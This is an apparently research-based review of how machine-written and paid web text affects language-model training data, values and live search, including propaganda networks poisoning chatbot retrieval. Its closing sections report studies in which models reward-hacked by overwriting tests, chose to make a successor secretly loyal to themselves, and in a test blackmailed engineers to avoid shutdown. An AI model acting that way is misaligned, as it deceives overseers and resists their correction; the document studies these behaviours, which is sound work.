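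That stock of old text doesn't cover new subjects, such as a law passed in 2026. If most of what people can find about the law is chatbot summaries, that subject is closer to the case where machine text replaces human text, even though the corpus as a whole has plenty of human text. News reports and official documents would supply fresh information, but many news publishers block crawlers.

Payment could reduce the share of fresh human text, both by adding machine-written pages and by driving out people who write their own text. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that some guarantees against collapse when data accumulates hold only if the amount of machine-written data grows no faster than linearly from one generation to the next. A sudden fall in the cost of writing can break that condition for a while. A fixed pool of advertising money limits the growth, unless the cost keeps falling.

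The simple theories are least realistic about filters, since most assume that developers take a random sample. A filter that removes unusual text can greatly speed up the loss of rare cases. If someone in the bell-curve example discards the most extreme 10% of the heights before fitting each new curve, the variance falls by about 38% per generation instead of 1%, and less than 1% of it remains after ten generations. This example assumes that new data replaces the old. Keeping old human pages would soften the effect, but only if the filter lets the unusual ones through. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites recent work that also finds that biased selection can speed up collapse, and adds that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

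Selection can also help if it brings in information that the models didn't have. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds that retraining on a model's own output doesn't cause collapse if an outside verifier, such as a person or a better model, checks the output first. Someone who corrects an error in a chatbot's article before publishing it provides such a check. FineWeb's layout rules don't provide one, because they don't test whether a page is true. Payment per view also selects text, but it depends on how many people open a post, not on whether the post is accurate.

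## Does it lower the quality of training data?

Moderate amounts of machine-written text don't seem to make models noticeably worse on standard tests after a single round of training. The evidence is indirect, because nobody appears to have trained the same model on matched crawls with and without machine-written pages. Standard tests are also bad at detecting some of the more likely kinds of damage, such as the loss of obscure facts.

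### Recent crawls that perform well

The evidence hardest to reconcile with clear harm comes from *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's online account of its project of the same name. The company trained 192 models of 1.8 billion parameters, two for each of 96 crawls. Each model trained on 27 billion tokens drawn at random from a single crawl, after basic filtering and the removal of near-copies. Some crawls produced far worse models than others, and the most recent crawls produced good ones.

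The builders wondered whether text from ChatGPT had helped. They knew of no foolproof detector, so they counted seven expressions that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". If the amount of machine-written text did not change between crawls, the frequency of these expressions should have stayed roughly constant. The frequency was roughly constant until spring 2023 and then rose steeply.

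Hugging Face drew no causal conclusion from this. Its researchers checked whether changes in the most common web addresses or leaked test questions explained why some crawls were better, and found that neither did. They concluded only that machine-written text "does not seem to drastically harm" the newest crawls, and that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

The proxy is crude, since people also write "dive into" (another of the seven), and articles about chatbots quote their phrases. The share of machine-written text was also modest. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues estimated imply that it was about a tenth of English-only pages in April 2024, when the last of these crawls took place. A small loss from that text could easily be hidden by the much larger differences between crawls. Some chatbot articles may even have replaced something worse, such as the incoherent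 keyword lists that FineWeb's builders found in the 2013 snapshot.

The closest thing to a replication is *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, October 2026). It counted four of the same expressions in FineWeb-Edu and in the human-written part of NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC corpus, and ran an open detector on both. The two measures were flat before ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards.

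They then trained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year of each corpus and tested it on text from every year. If L(s, t) is the prediction error on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the cost of training on the wrong year is

L(s, t) − L(t, t)

This loss of accuracy grew steadily with the number of years between the training text and the test text. It was larger for models trained on old text and tested on new text than for the reverse. A developer who avoids contamination by using only crawls from before ChatGPT therefore gives up some accuracy on recent text.

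But some of that recent text is chatbot prose, and a model that has never trained on chatbot prose will probably predict it less well. A test on recent web pages can therefore make a contaminated corpus look better than it is. Thomas and colleagues didn't separate this effect from the many other changes. Documents had been getting longer and easier to compress since well before 2022, and Common Crawl widened its coverage in 2017. Any comparison of crawls by date mixes these changes with the spread of machine-written text.

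### Text that developers rewrite on purpose

Experiments with synthetic data avoid the problem of dates because the developers know which text a model wrote. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA built a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them machine-written. NVIDIA sorted web pages by quality and gave the worst and the best to a model with 12 billion parameters. The model rewrote the worst pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove noise and errors. It also produced Wikipedia-style versions, questions with answers, condensed passages and lists of facts from the best pages.

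To help keep the text accurate, the researchers told the model to preserve numbers and other concrete details, and they gave it short passages because it oversimplified long ones. They also threw out incomplete and very short results.

To test the corpus, Su and colleagues trained models of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, 73% of them from the web corpus being compared. With a high-quality selection from Nemotron-CC, a little under half of it synthetic, the model scored 59.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. With DCLM-baseline it scored 53.4. But NVIDIA also chose different human-written pages, which may explain some of the difference. When they tested the rewriting by itself, the average score over several tests rose from 52.5 to 54.0 for low-quality pages and from 55.8 to 56.7 for high-quality ones, though scores on some tests fell slightly.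 Some of the synthetic text was multiple-choice questions, so part of the gain may come from practice with the format.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) varied the kind and amount of synthetic text more systematically. The study trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic text in three styles: web pages rewritten in clear prose, web pages turned into questions and answers, and textbook chapters on subjects taken from web pages.

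Training only on rewritten pages was no better than training on ordinary web text. But in the larger training runs, a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than web text alone. In a finer search over ten proportions, the best share of rewritten text was around 30%.

Models trained only on the textbooks had clearly higher errors than models trained on web text. A model of 1 billion parameters still did worse than with web text alone when textbooks made up two thirds of its training data. When they made up one third, it did better after about 20 billion tokens, but the advantage seemed to shrink in larger models. For small models and small amounts of data, the best share of textbook text was often below 5%.

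Two features of the study favour synthetic text. Kang and colleagues compared it with unfiltered Common Crawl, so rewriting could have improved the results just by removing noise that an ordinary filter would also have removed. They also judged models by their average error in predicting text and didn't use tests of knowledge or ability.

### Why rewritten pages are a poor guide to paid text

In August 2026, 33% of English-only pages were machine-written, which is close to the best share of about 30%. The two figures describe different kinds of text, so their closeness doesn't show that the web has reached an ideal mixture. NVIDIA's model started from a page that already contained information and was instructed to preserve it. The owner of an advertising-funded site who asks a chatbot whether boiled eggs can be frozen may supply only the title, so the article contains only what the chatbot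 has already learned, plus its mistakes.

The textbooks are closer to paid articles, because the model wrote them from a subject or outline instead of rewriting a page. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that rewriting existing pages gives better coverage and variety at lower cost than having a model write from scratch. But the textbooks are probably still better than most paid articles, because Kang and colleagues asked for accuracy, clear definitions and worked examples, and changed the intended audience to get more variety.

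A developer can also drop a prompt that produces bad training text, but someone paid by the view will keep using it if the articles attract readers. Better chatbots may not solve the problem either. When Kang and colleagues compared generators of different sizes, pages rewritten by a model with 8 billion parameters were better training text than those from a model with 3 billion, but a model with 70 billion brought no further improvement, and for pages in clear prose its output was worse.

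### How much junk a large model can absorb

Low-quality text doesn't necessarily make a model worse. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on about 670 million tokens of Common Crawl from before 2023, either unfiltered or after one of five filters. Small models did better with filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best with the unfiltered text after enough passes over the data.

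In one test, the researchers then deliberately added extra web pages with the words in each shuffled. A model with 330 million parameters performed better with most amounts of shuffled text than with none, perhaps because "France" and "Paris" still appear on the same page after shuffling. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can handle good and bad text separately, so the bad text doesn't interfere.

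They project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their crawl archive would beat training on data from a standard filter only at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. Below that amount of computing, filtering still helps.

More importantly for paid posting, Mohri and colleagues don't expect models to tolerate false text that looks like good text. A model can learn that shuffled words belong to a different kind of document, but it would learn the wrong capital from enough well-written pages stating that Copenhagen is the capital of France. An invented court case in fluent prose is much closer to those pages than to shuffled words. Mohri and colleagues think well-written false pages are rare in old crawls. In a small check of pages related to exam questions in four subjects, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those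 that contradicted it by more than ten to one. They call the effect of AI-generated text unclear, and their archive contains very little of it.

### The "brain rot" experiment

The most striking evidence of harm concerns popular posts. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) took a million public Twitter posts written between 2021 and 2023 and selected junk in two ways. In the first, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and reposts, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. In the second, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into good ones and junk, such as clickbait and exaggerated claims, and agreed with human judges 76% of the time.

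The researchers further trained four finished chatbots on either junk or control posts, using the same number of tokens for each. They then gave all of them the same short instruction training. The table shows the results for Meta's Llama 3 8B.

| Test | Before | Long, ignored posts | Short, popular posts | Posts judged good | Posts judged junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
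| Finding and combining facts in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Following harmful instructions (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

Most of the model's mistakes on the science questions came from answering without reasoning first, perhaps because it had been trained on posts of under 30 tokens. But length wasn't the only cause. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, the junk group scored 16.6 points below the control group on these questions, compared with 10 points below when they selected by length alone.

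Further training repaired only part of the damage. The researchers trained the damaged model on ten times as many instructions as before, almost five times the amount of text in the junk. This narrowed its gap with the original model from 20 points to 17.3 on the science questions and from 23 points to 9 on long texts.

The researchers did not choose posts for being machine-written, and many of the posts are older than ChatGPT, so the experiment is not direct evidence about chatbot text. It is relevant to payment because X's old scheme and Facebook's bonuses rewarded the same engagement that the researchers used to classify posts as junk. Still, much paid machine-written text differs from the junk posts. The courtroom thread was popular but many times longer, and an article about eggs may have hardly any readers.

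The amount of junk also matters. At that stage, the model trained only on the junk set, about 1.2 million tokens, whereas a pretraining corpus would mix such posts with trillions of other tokens. When only 20% of the posts were short and popular, the model scored 71.2 on the science questions, less than a point below the control group. When posts were sorted by quality instead, even 80% junk did not measurably lower the score on that test. Some results also suggest that the model reacts strongly to any extra training. Its score for psychopathy on a personality test rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on the long, ignored posts, and to 75.7 after training on the popular ones.

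### What standard tests can miss

A model can get much worse on rare material while its average error barely changes. If one token in 10,000 concerns obscure subjects and the model's error on those tokens rises by half, its average error rises by about 0.005%, too little for any developer to notice in an overall score.

Less variety is one possible cause of such losses. Dolezal and colleagues used a small model to turn each new web page in their sample into numbers that represent its meaning, then compared pairs of pages. Identical pages score 1 and unrelated pages score about 0. Machine-written pages averaged 0.070, a third higher than the 0.053 for other pages. New pages as a whole also tended to be more similar in months with more machine-written text. Two random pages have little in common in either group, and some of the difference may arise because chatbots write more about certain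 subjects, such as business.

Machine-written text also seems to have a narrower vocabulary. According to *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of earlier research, all but two of the studies that measured this found less varied wording. It isn't clear how much that matters for training. Kang and colleagues found a slightly narrower vocabulary in their synthetic text than in Common Crawl, yet training on the best mixtures with synthetic text worked better than training on Common Crawl alone.

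Repeated errors are probably a bigger concern. Suppose 20 pages correctly state that a small town's bridge opened in 1911, and a content farm publishes 60 articles, all written by the same chatbot, that give the year as 1912. If a model's predictions match the frequencies in its training text, it will give 1912 a probability of 75%. Sixty careless people would have made different mistakes, so 1911 could still have been the most common answer.

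Dolezal and colleagues found that the share of false claims didn't rise in months with more machine-written text. They had a language model extract up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people checked claims against reliable sources. With only 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also counted a claim as false only if the checkers found evidence against it, so an invented detail about an obscure bridge would probably be labelled "not enough evidence".

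Chatbots can also leave facts out. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), a chatbot rewriting news articles omitted names of people, places and organisations more than twice as often as human writers who adapted the same sources. If people dropped 10% of the names in each rewrite and a chatbot dropped 20%, three successive rewrites would leave 73% of the names in the human version and 51% in the chatbot's. As the title suggests, the rewrites can still make news coverage more varied overall, so measuring variety wouldn't reveal the missing names.

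Smaller languages are more exposed to these problems because they have fewer human-written pages to outweigh the machine-written ones. Machine translation lets a site owner reuse English articles in dozens of languages at little cost. If the owner of the 18 egg-style sites translated all 290,000 posts into a language that had 500,000 web pages, the translations would make up 37% of the pages in that language. A model trained on those pages would learn the language partly from translation errors, and would learn more about the subjects of English content farms than about the places where the language is spoken.

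A date cut-off offers less protection here because translation programs were in wide use long before ChatGPT, so an old snapshot may still contain machine-translated pages. The experiments on training quality described above tested models almost entirely in English, so their good results are weak evidence about other languages.

### The missing experiment

To test the effect of machine-written pages directly, researchers could build two corpora of equal size from a recent crawl. They would keep the machine-written pages in one and replace them in the other with human-written pages of similar date, length and subject from similar sites. They would then train otherwise identical models on both, at several sizes, and test them on new text known to be written by people and on rare facts, as well as on standard benchmarks.

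*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) comes close to testing this on a small scale, but its models train on their own output over nine generations. Filtering with a detector gave better results than perfectly removing all machine-written text. This suggests that some of the generated text was useful, although perfect removal may also have left less text to train on.

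Running a detector over the training data for such an experiment would be practical. Penedo and colleagues compared filters using models trained on 28 billion tokens, or about 35 million pages of 800 tokens each. At the speed Visokay and colleagues reported for Open Pangram, one machine could check that many pages in two weeks. The detector's mistakes are a bigger obstacle. Removing the pages it flags would leave many machine-written ones behind, so the experiment would measure the effect of only part of the contamination.

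Researchers could avoid relying on detectors by taking pages from before ChatGPT and replacing a third of them with articles that a chatbot writes from only a title. They would then know which pages were machine-written, though the result would depend on how well their prompts imitated real content farms. To learn about the effect of payment, they would also need a version of the recent crawl without the machine-written pages that carry advertising.

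## What values does text written for engagement carry?

The "values" of a text here are what it presents as good, whom it flatters or attacks, how it treats the truth and what it promotes. Readers can check all four, even though a text has no beliefs. The invented courtroom thread, for example, presents a child's loyalty as admirable, turns readers against the people who framed his mother, passes off fiction as fact and promotes the account that posted it.

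The values in text written for engagement can come from three sources. The first is the language model that wrote the text, since models have tendencies that show in their writing. The second is payment by the view or reaction, which favours some texts over others, whatever their authors think. The third is a sponsor, who may pay for a text because of its message.

### The habits of the generating model

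Machine-written text tends to be cheerful. Dolezal and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on the first 500 characters of each page in their Internet Archive sample. Machine-written pages had an average positive score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other pages. Months with more machine-written text also had a larger share of positive pages, with a correlation of 0.56.

The monthly correlation is weak evidence, because the machine-written share rose over most of the 33 months and anything else that rose in that time would correlate with it. Comparing the two groups of pages avoids that problem, but machine-written sites more often have something to sell, and a page that sells something, such as a plumber's list of services, tends to be cheerful whoever writes it. Another weakness is that the classifier was trained on tweets, which are quite different from web pages.

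The gap is smaller when people and models write the same kind of text. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, three models imitated particular news outlets, and their articles were 0.07 to 0.18 standard deviations more positive than the journalists' articles. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average generated article is more positive than 53% to 57% of the journalists' articles. The two studies use different scales, but the contrast suggests that much of the gap between web pages comes from differences in subject and purpose.

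Emotional tone also depends on the kind of text. In the studies reviewed in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, generated text is consistently more often neutral than human-written text, but results differ on whether it is more positive or more negative. Generated news, for instance, contains less fear and anger than human-written news, while generated hotel reviews are more emotional than those by real guests.

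Readers describe machine-written text as cautious as well as cheerful. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), frequent ChatGPT users who were good at recognising its output described it as "safe", with overly optimistic conclusions. Students surveyed for *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) mentioned a "lack of opinions", and one compared such text to a "boiler-plate answer". The students described what they associate with AI writing, so their answers may leave out machine-written text that they took for human.

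Text without strong opinions can still mislead. An article that lists the claimed benefits of both a proven drug and a useless supplement makes the supplement look better than it is.

Besides finding no rise in false claims, Dolezal and colleagues found no significant correlation between the amount of machine-written text and either the number of outgoing links (−0.12) or similarity of style (0.24). In their survey, however, 83% of American adults agreed that distinct writing styles are giving way to a uniform voice. The style measure, which the paper's methods section describes as the overlap in three-character sequences between two pages, is crude. An article about eggs and one about tax law can share a chatbot's tone without sharing many more of those sequences than two human-written articles would.

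### What payment selects

Payment can pull text away from these habits even if nobody sets out to mislead. Suppose that 5% of a producer's posts contain an invented detail, and that those posts earn r times as much as the rest. If the producer makes more of each kind in proportion to its earnings, the odds that a post contains an invention after k rounds are

(0.05 / 0.95) × rᵏ

If posts containing an invention earn twice as much as other posts, they make up 63% of the total after five rounds. If they earn only 10% more, they make up 8%. The producer doesn't need to know why some posts do better.

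*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this kind of selection on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay truthful. They wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most of the simulated people preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the reasons those people gave.

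The gains were modest. After training with the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat the original model's 57.5% of the time. Llama won 54.9% of its election contests and 55.9% of sales contests, while Qwen barely improved at sales. GPT-4o then judged how often the messages were deceptive or harmful. The before-and-after figures below are for the second method, and the average changes cover both models and both methods.

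| What the judge looked for | Qwen | Llama | Average change | Average change with a different simulated audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading product claims | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +29% | +18% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | +25% | 0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +71% | +9% |
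| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | +22% | −6% |

Some of the percentage changes look dramatic because the starting rates are low. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from about 17 posts to 49 in a test of 1,024 articles, an increase of 189%. Llama's fell by 29%. The abstract also pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 points in the elections with increases in disinformation and populism from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points.

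The simulated audience is a weak stand-in for real readers. Its members see the two messages but not the news article, so they cannot check an invented death toll against it. El and Zou acknowledge that real people could draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication. The results also depend on how the audience is described. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with details such as age, education and income, populism and misleading product claims still rose on average, but most of the other increases shrank or disappeared.

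El and Zou tested one result on people. They asked participants which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and participants chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This supports the use of simulated customers, but El and Zou report no such test for elections or social media. The result also doesn't show that false claims are why the new descriptions sell better.

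Another source of doubt is the use of GPT-4o as the judge. Its labels for social media disinformation matched human labels in 18 of 20 cases, but 20 cases are too few to establish that it can accurately measure rates of 2% to 5%. It also applied a strict standard, counting one post as disinformation because the post gave 80 deaths in a bombing where the article reported at least 78. That is an error, but not an invention like those in the courtroom thread. The experiment therefore gives fair evidence that selection for approval increases exaggerated sales claims and populist rhetoric, and weaker evidence that it increases outright falsehood.

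There is less evidence from real platforms, and it is mostly single cases, such as the Mississippi man's outrage posts and the prize-winning article on X about alleged corruption. The comparison of AI-assisted posts with other posts by the same author is more systematic. If producers copy the features associated with more engagement in that comparison, readers will get more requests to react and fewer sources to check. None of this evidence separates what the ranking system promoted from what readers would have chosen anyway.

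Different ways of paying for text probably favour different values. Payment per reaction encourages strong feelings, which works against a chatbot's usual caution. A commission on sales encourages praise, which a chatbot supplies readily. An advertising-funded article about freezing eggs mainly needs to appear in search results, so its owner has little reason to change the chatbot's default tone.

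### Text planted for live search

A sponsor who pays for a particular message may not need human readers if a chatbot repeats it. The chatbot can find the text through live search, by looking up web pages while it answers a question, or the model behind it can be trained on the text. Live search leaves the model unchanged, and the chatbot's operator can block an unwanted site at once. Training changes the model's parameters, and blocking the site afterwards doesn't reverse that.

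Product promotion on forums is mainly aimed at live search. 404 Media reports that companies promote their products on Reddit because AI search tools often draw on it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) raises the same concern about agents that search the web and write long reports. Promotional posts could also end up in training data, because Google and OpenAI have agreements to access Reddit's posts.

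The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to produce propaganda in many languages. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. But according to The Decoder, one of its sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, so human readers are unlikely to be the main target.

The network became famous through an audit for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten chatbots on false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the stories in about 33% of their answers. According to The Decoder's breakdown, they debunked the stories in 48% and gave no clear answer in 18%.

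Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning live search. Meduza's headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), changed this to a claim about training. It is hard to determine from an audit of finished chatbots whether a claim came from training data or live search, but a link to a Pravda page in an answer suggests live search.

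A later audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. In April 2025 its researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to the Pravda network. Only four answers used those links to support disinformation.

The choice of questions accounts for part of the difference. Three of the 13 were about widely debunked claims, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to Pravda. Five came from NewsGuard's audit and produced links in 14 of 160 answers. The other five closely matched obscure Pravda stories and produced 20 links in 160 answers. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

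The researchers attribute the links to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than to successful "grooming" of chatbots by the network. But the two explanations are compatible. A sponsor who wants a chatbot to repeat a story would do best to invent one that no reliable source has covered, which both creates a data void and fills it. The researchers expected successful grooming to produce links across all kinds of questions, but a campaign based on obscure, invented stories would produce the pattern they found.

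Other audits suggest that Pravda is a small part of what chatbots cite from Russian state sources. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested four chatbots with 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Nearly 18% of answers cited a source attributed to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT, but only two links across all the answers led to the Pravda network. Neutral questions produced Russian state sources 11% of the time, compared with 24% for questions that demanded material for a pro-Russian view. The 18% figure can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's 33%, because a chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it.

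In a more recent NewsGuard audit, which also concerned live search, the chatbot Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods 15% of the time when asked about them as a typical user would, and cited Russian state-affiliated media every time.

### Text planted for training

Evidence that sponsored text reaches training data comes mainly from the Common Crawl archive. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab counted 37 articles from Pravda's English site in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). The site gives crawlers a full list of its pages, which makes them easy to collect. The articles are still a tiny fraction of the archive, but they could make up much of what it contains on an obscure claim.

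To test whether Llama 3.1 405B had memorised such text, DFRLab gave the version without chatbot training the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest. The test couldn't cover most Pravda articles, because they appeared after the model's training data end in December 2023. But the model reproduced almost word for word an RT article from January 2023 with a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times that year.

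The test failed for a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered them out. But the failure doesn't prove that the pages were absent from the training data, because models usually reproduce only text that appeared there many times.

Many sites belonging to Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, load their articles with JavaScript. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so its archive holds empty pages for them. But the same sites also carry paid press releases as ordinary text, which the crawler can read. Llama reproduced one release almost word for word, in which China's state broadcaster CGTN announced a documentary on the Iraq War. It also completed the phone numbers and addresses of public relations firms. Text that somebody had paid to put on the web had therefore very probably ended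 up in Llama's training data, although no language model needs to have written it.

Developers can remove known propaganda sites more easily than machine-written text in general, because they only need a list of addresses. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the builders of a model for European languages excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions before training. Copies on other sites are harder to catch. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia articles often cite Pravda pages as sources, so a claim could enter a corpus through Wikipedia even if the builders blocked every Pravda site.

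State media is a larger source of sponsored text, though people write much of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text in the FineWeb web data. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found state-coordinated media in open training corpora, and tested whether it changes models' output.

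## Do models keep the values in their training text?

An assistant built on Llama 3.1 wouldn't necessarily promote false RT stories, even though the model had memorised one. Models learn many kinds of writing, and post-training changes which ones they use, so a model that has learned how propagandists write can still answer questions carefully.

### Many writers, one assistant

In pretraining, a model has to predict text by reporters, novelists, advertisers and people arguing on forums. It predicts better if it can infer from the start of a text what kind of writer produced it. In simplified form, if k stands for a kind of writer, the probability of the next token is

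p(next | text so far) = Σₖ p(k | text so far) × p(next | k, text so far)

Suppose 90% of stories about trials come from reporters and 10% from people posting for views. If 0.2% of the reporters' stories and 20% of the stories written for views contain an invented twist, a model trained on them will invent one about 2.2% of the time. If paid posting doubles the number of stories written for views, that rises to 3.8%. Post-training then rewards answers typical of a careful writer. If it cuts the share of stories the model writes in the style of people posting for views to 1%, the model invents a twist only 0.4% of the time. But the model can still write one, and a prompt that reads like the start of a viral thread could bring that share much of the way back up.

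In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, their term for these kinds of writer, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of their evidence is behaviour that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. When they began Claude Opus 4's answer with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to say that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When later prompted to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

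The Pangolin result suggests that text about AI assistants can change how an assistant behaves. The invented courtroom thread contains nothing about assistants, so it mainly makes one kind of human writer more common. Other machine-written text might have more influence, because much of it sounds like a chatbot and a model could associate its tone with the Assistant. This is a guess based on the theory of Marks and colleagues, who are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

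### Text about good and bad AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better text in a final stage called midtraining. They varied how much of the text was about AI. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove documents about AI, which cut the pretraining text by 9.3%. For others, they added machine-written articles, lectures and stories in which an AI either behaves well or misbehaves in a high-stakes situation. The added documents made up about 1% of the text, or 5.5 billion tokens. Some models got only about 500 million tokens of them, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage at the end.

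The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against what the developers want. All the models received the same post-training, with about 2 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

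| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misbehaving AI added in midtraining | 67% | 45% |
| Misbehaving AI added at the very end | 74% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AI added in midtraining | 6% | 24% |
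| Well-behaved AI added at the very end | 1% | 15% |

A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that the model became more inclined to misbehave. The scores of 67% and 74% are more convincing. Tice and colleagues also asked 1,503 questions about scenarios their documents didn't cover. Before post-training, adding documents about well-behaved AI throughout the training text cut misaligned choices on these questions from 40% to 6%, while adding documents about misbehaving AI throughout left them at 40%.

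The effect of the good examples survived post-training, but the effect of the bad examples was less predictable. The model that read about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining ended up behaving better than the one that read an ordinary amount of such text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. When they added the bad examples late, a much smaller amount left the finished model about ten points worse than the ordinary one. Most web text enters during the main stage of pretraining, which may offer some protection. A developer who updates a model by training it further on recent crawls would lose that protection.

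The experiment has several limits. The multiple-choice questions measure what a model selects, which may differ from what it would do with real tools and a long task. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Their post-training data on safety dealt mainly with harmful requests from users, and data aimed at deception or power-seeking might have removed more of the effect. The added documents closely matched the test questions. When the researchers instead used fiction with well-behaved AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the effect was much smaller. Ordinary paid posts resemble the test questions even less than this fiction does.

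### What survives post-training

Hu, Wright and colleagues report a similar but preliminary experiment at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose, for example by rewriting a test so that faulty code passes. The researchers generated two sets of documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said Claude never does it. Training Haiku, a small Claude model, on the first set raised its rate of reward hacking from 4.1% to 7.2%, while training it on the second set instead lowered the rate to 2.9%.

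After realistic post-training, attempts to overwrite tests fell to zero or nearly zero, and most of the increase in deception disappeared. Small increases in milder reward hacking remained, though some may have been noise. Hu and colleagues expect a full commercial pipeline would have removed more.

Another experiment suggests that post-training can hide a tendency without removing it. The researchers trained models to be helpful, which left almost no visible reward-seeking, and then trained them in a way that rewarded hacking. All the models hacked more, but those trained earlier on text about Claude hacking showed much more reward-seeking than the others. The researchers used 92 to 150 million tokens on this one subject, repeated three times, so the experiment doesn't show what a few scattered web pages would do.

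Post-training also fails to cover some situations. In a test with a fictional scenario, some Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, largely attribute this to safety training that consisted mostly of chats, whereas in the test the model acted on its own with software tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

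If they are right, values from web text should matter most in situations that developers forgot to cover. Developers are likely to test how an assistant responds to a request for a bomb recipe, but fewer will check whether it exaggerates the benefits of an obscure supplement. An article written to sell the supplement could therefore have more influence on the assistant's answers about it.

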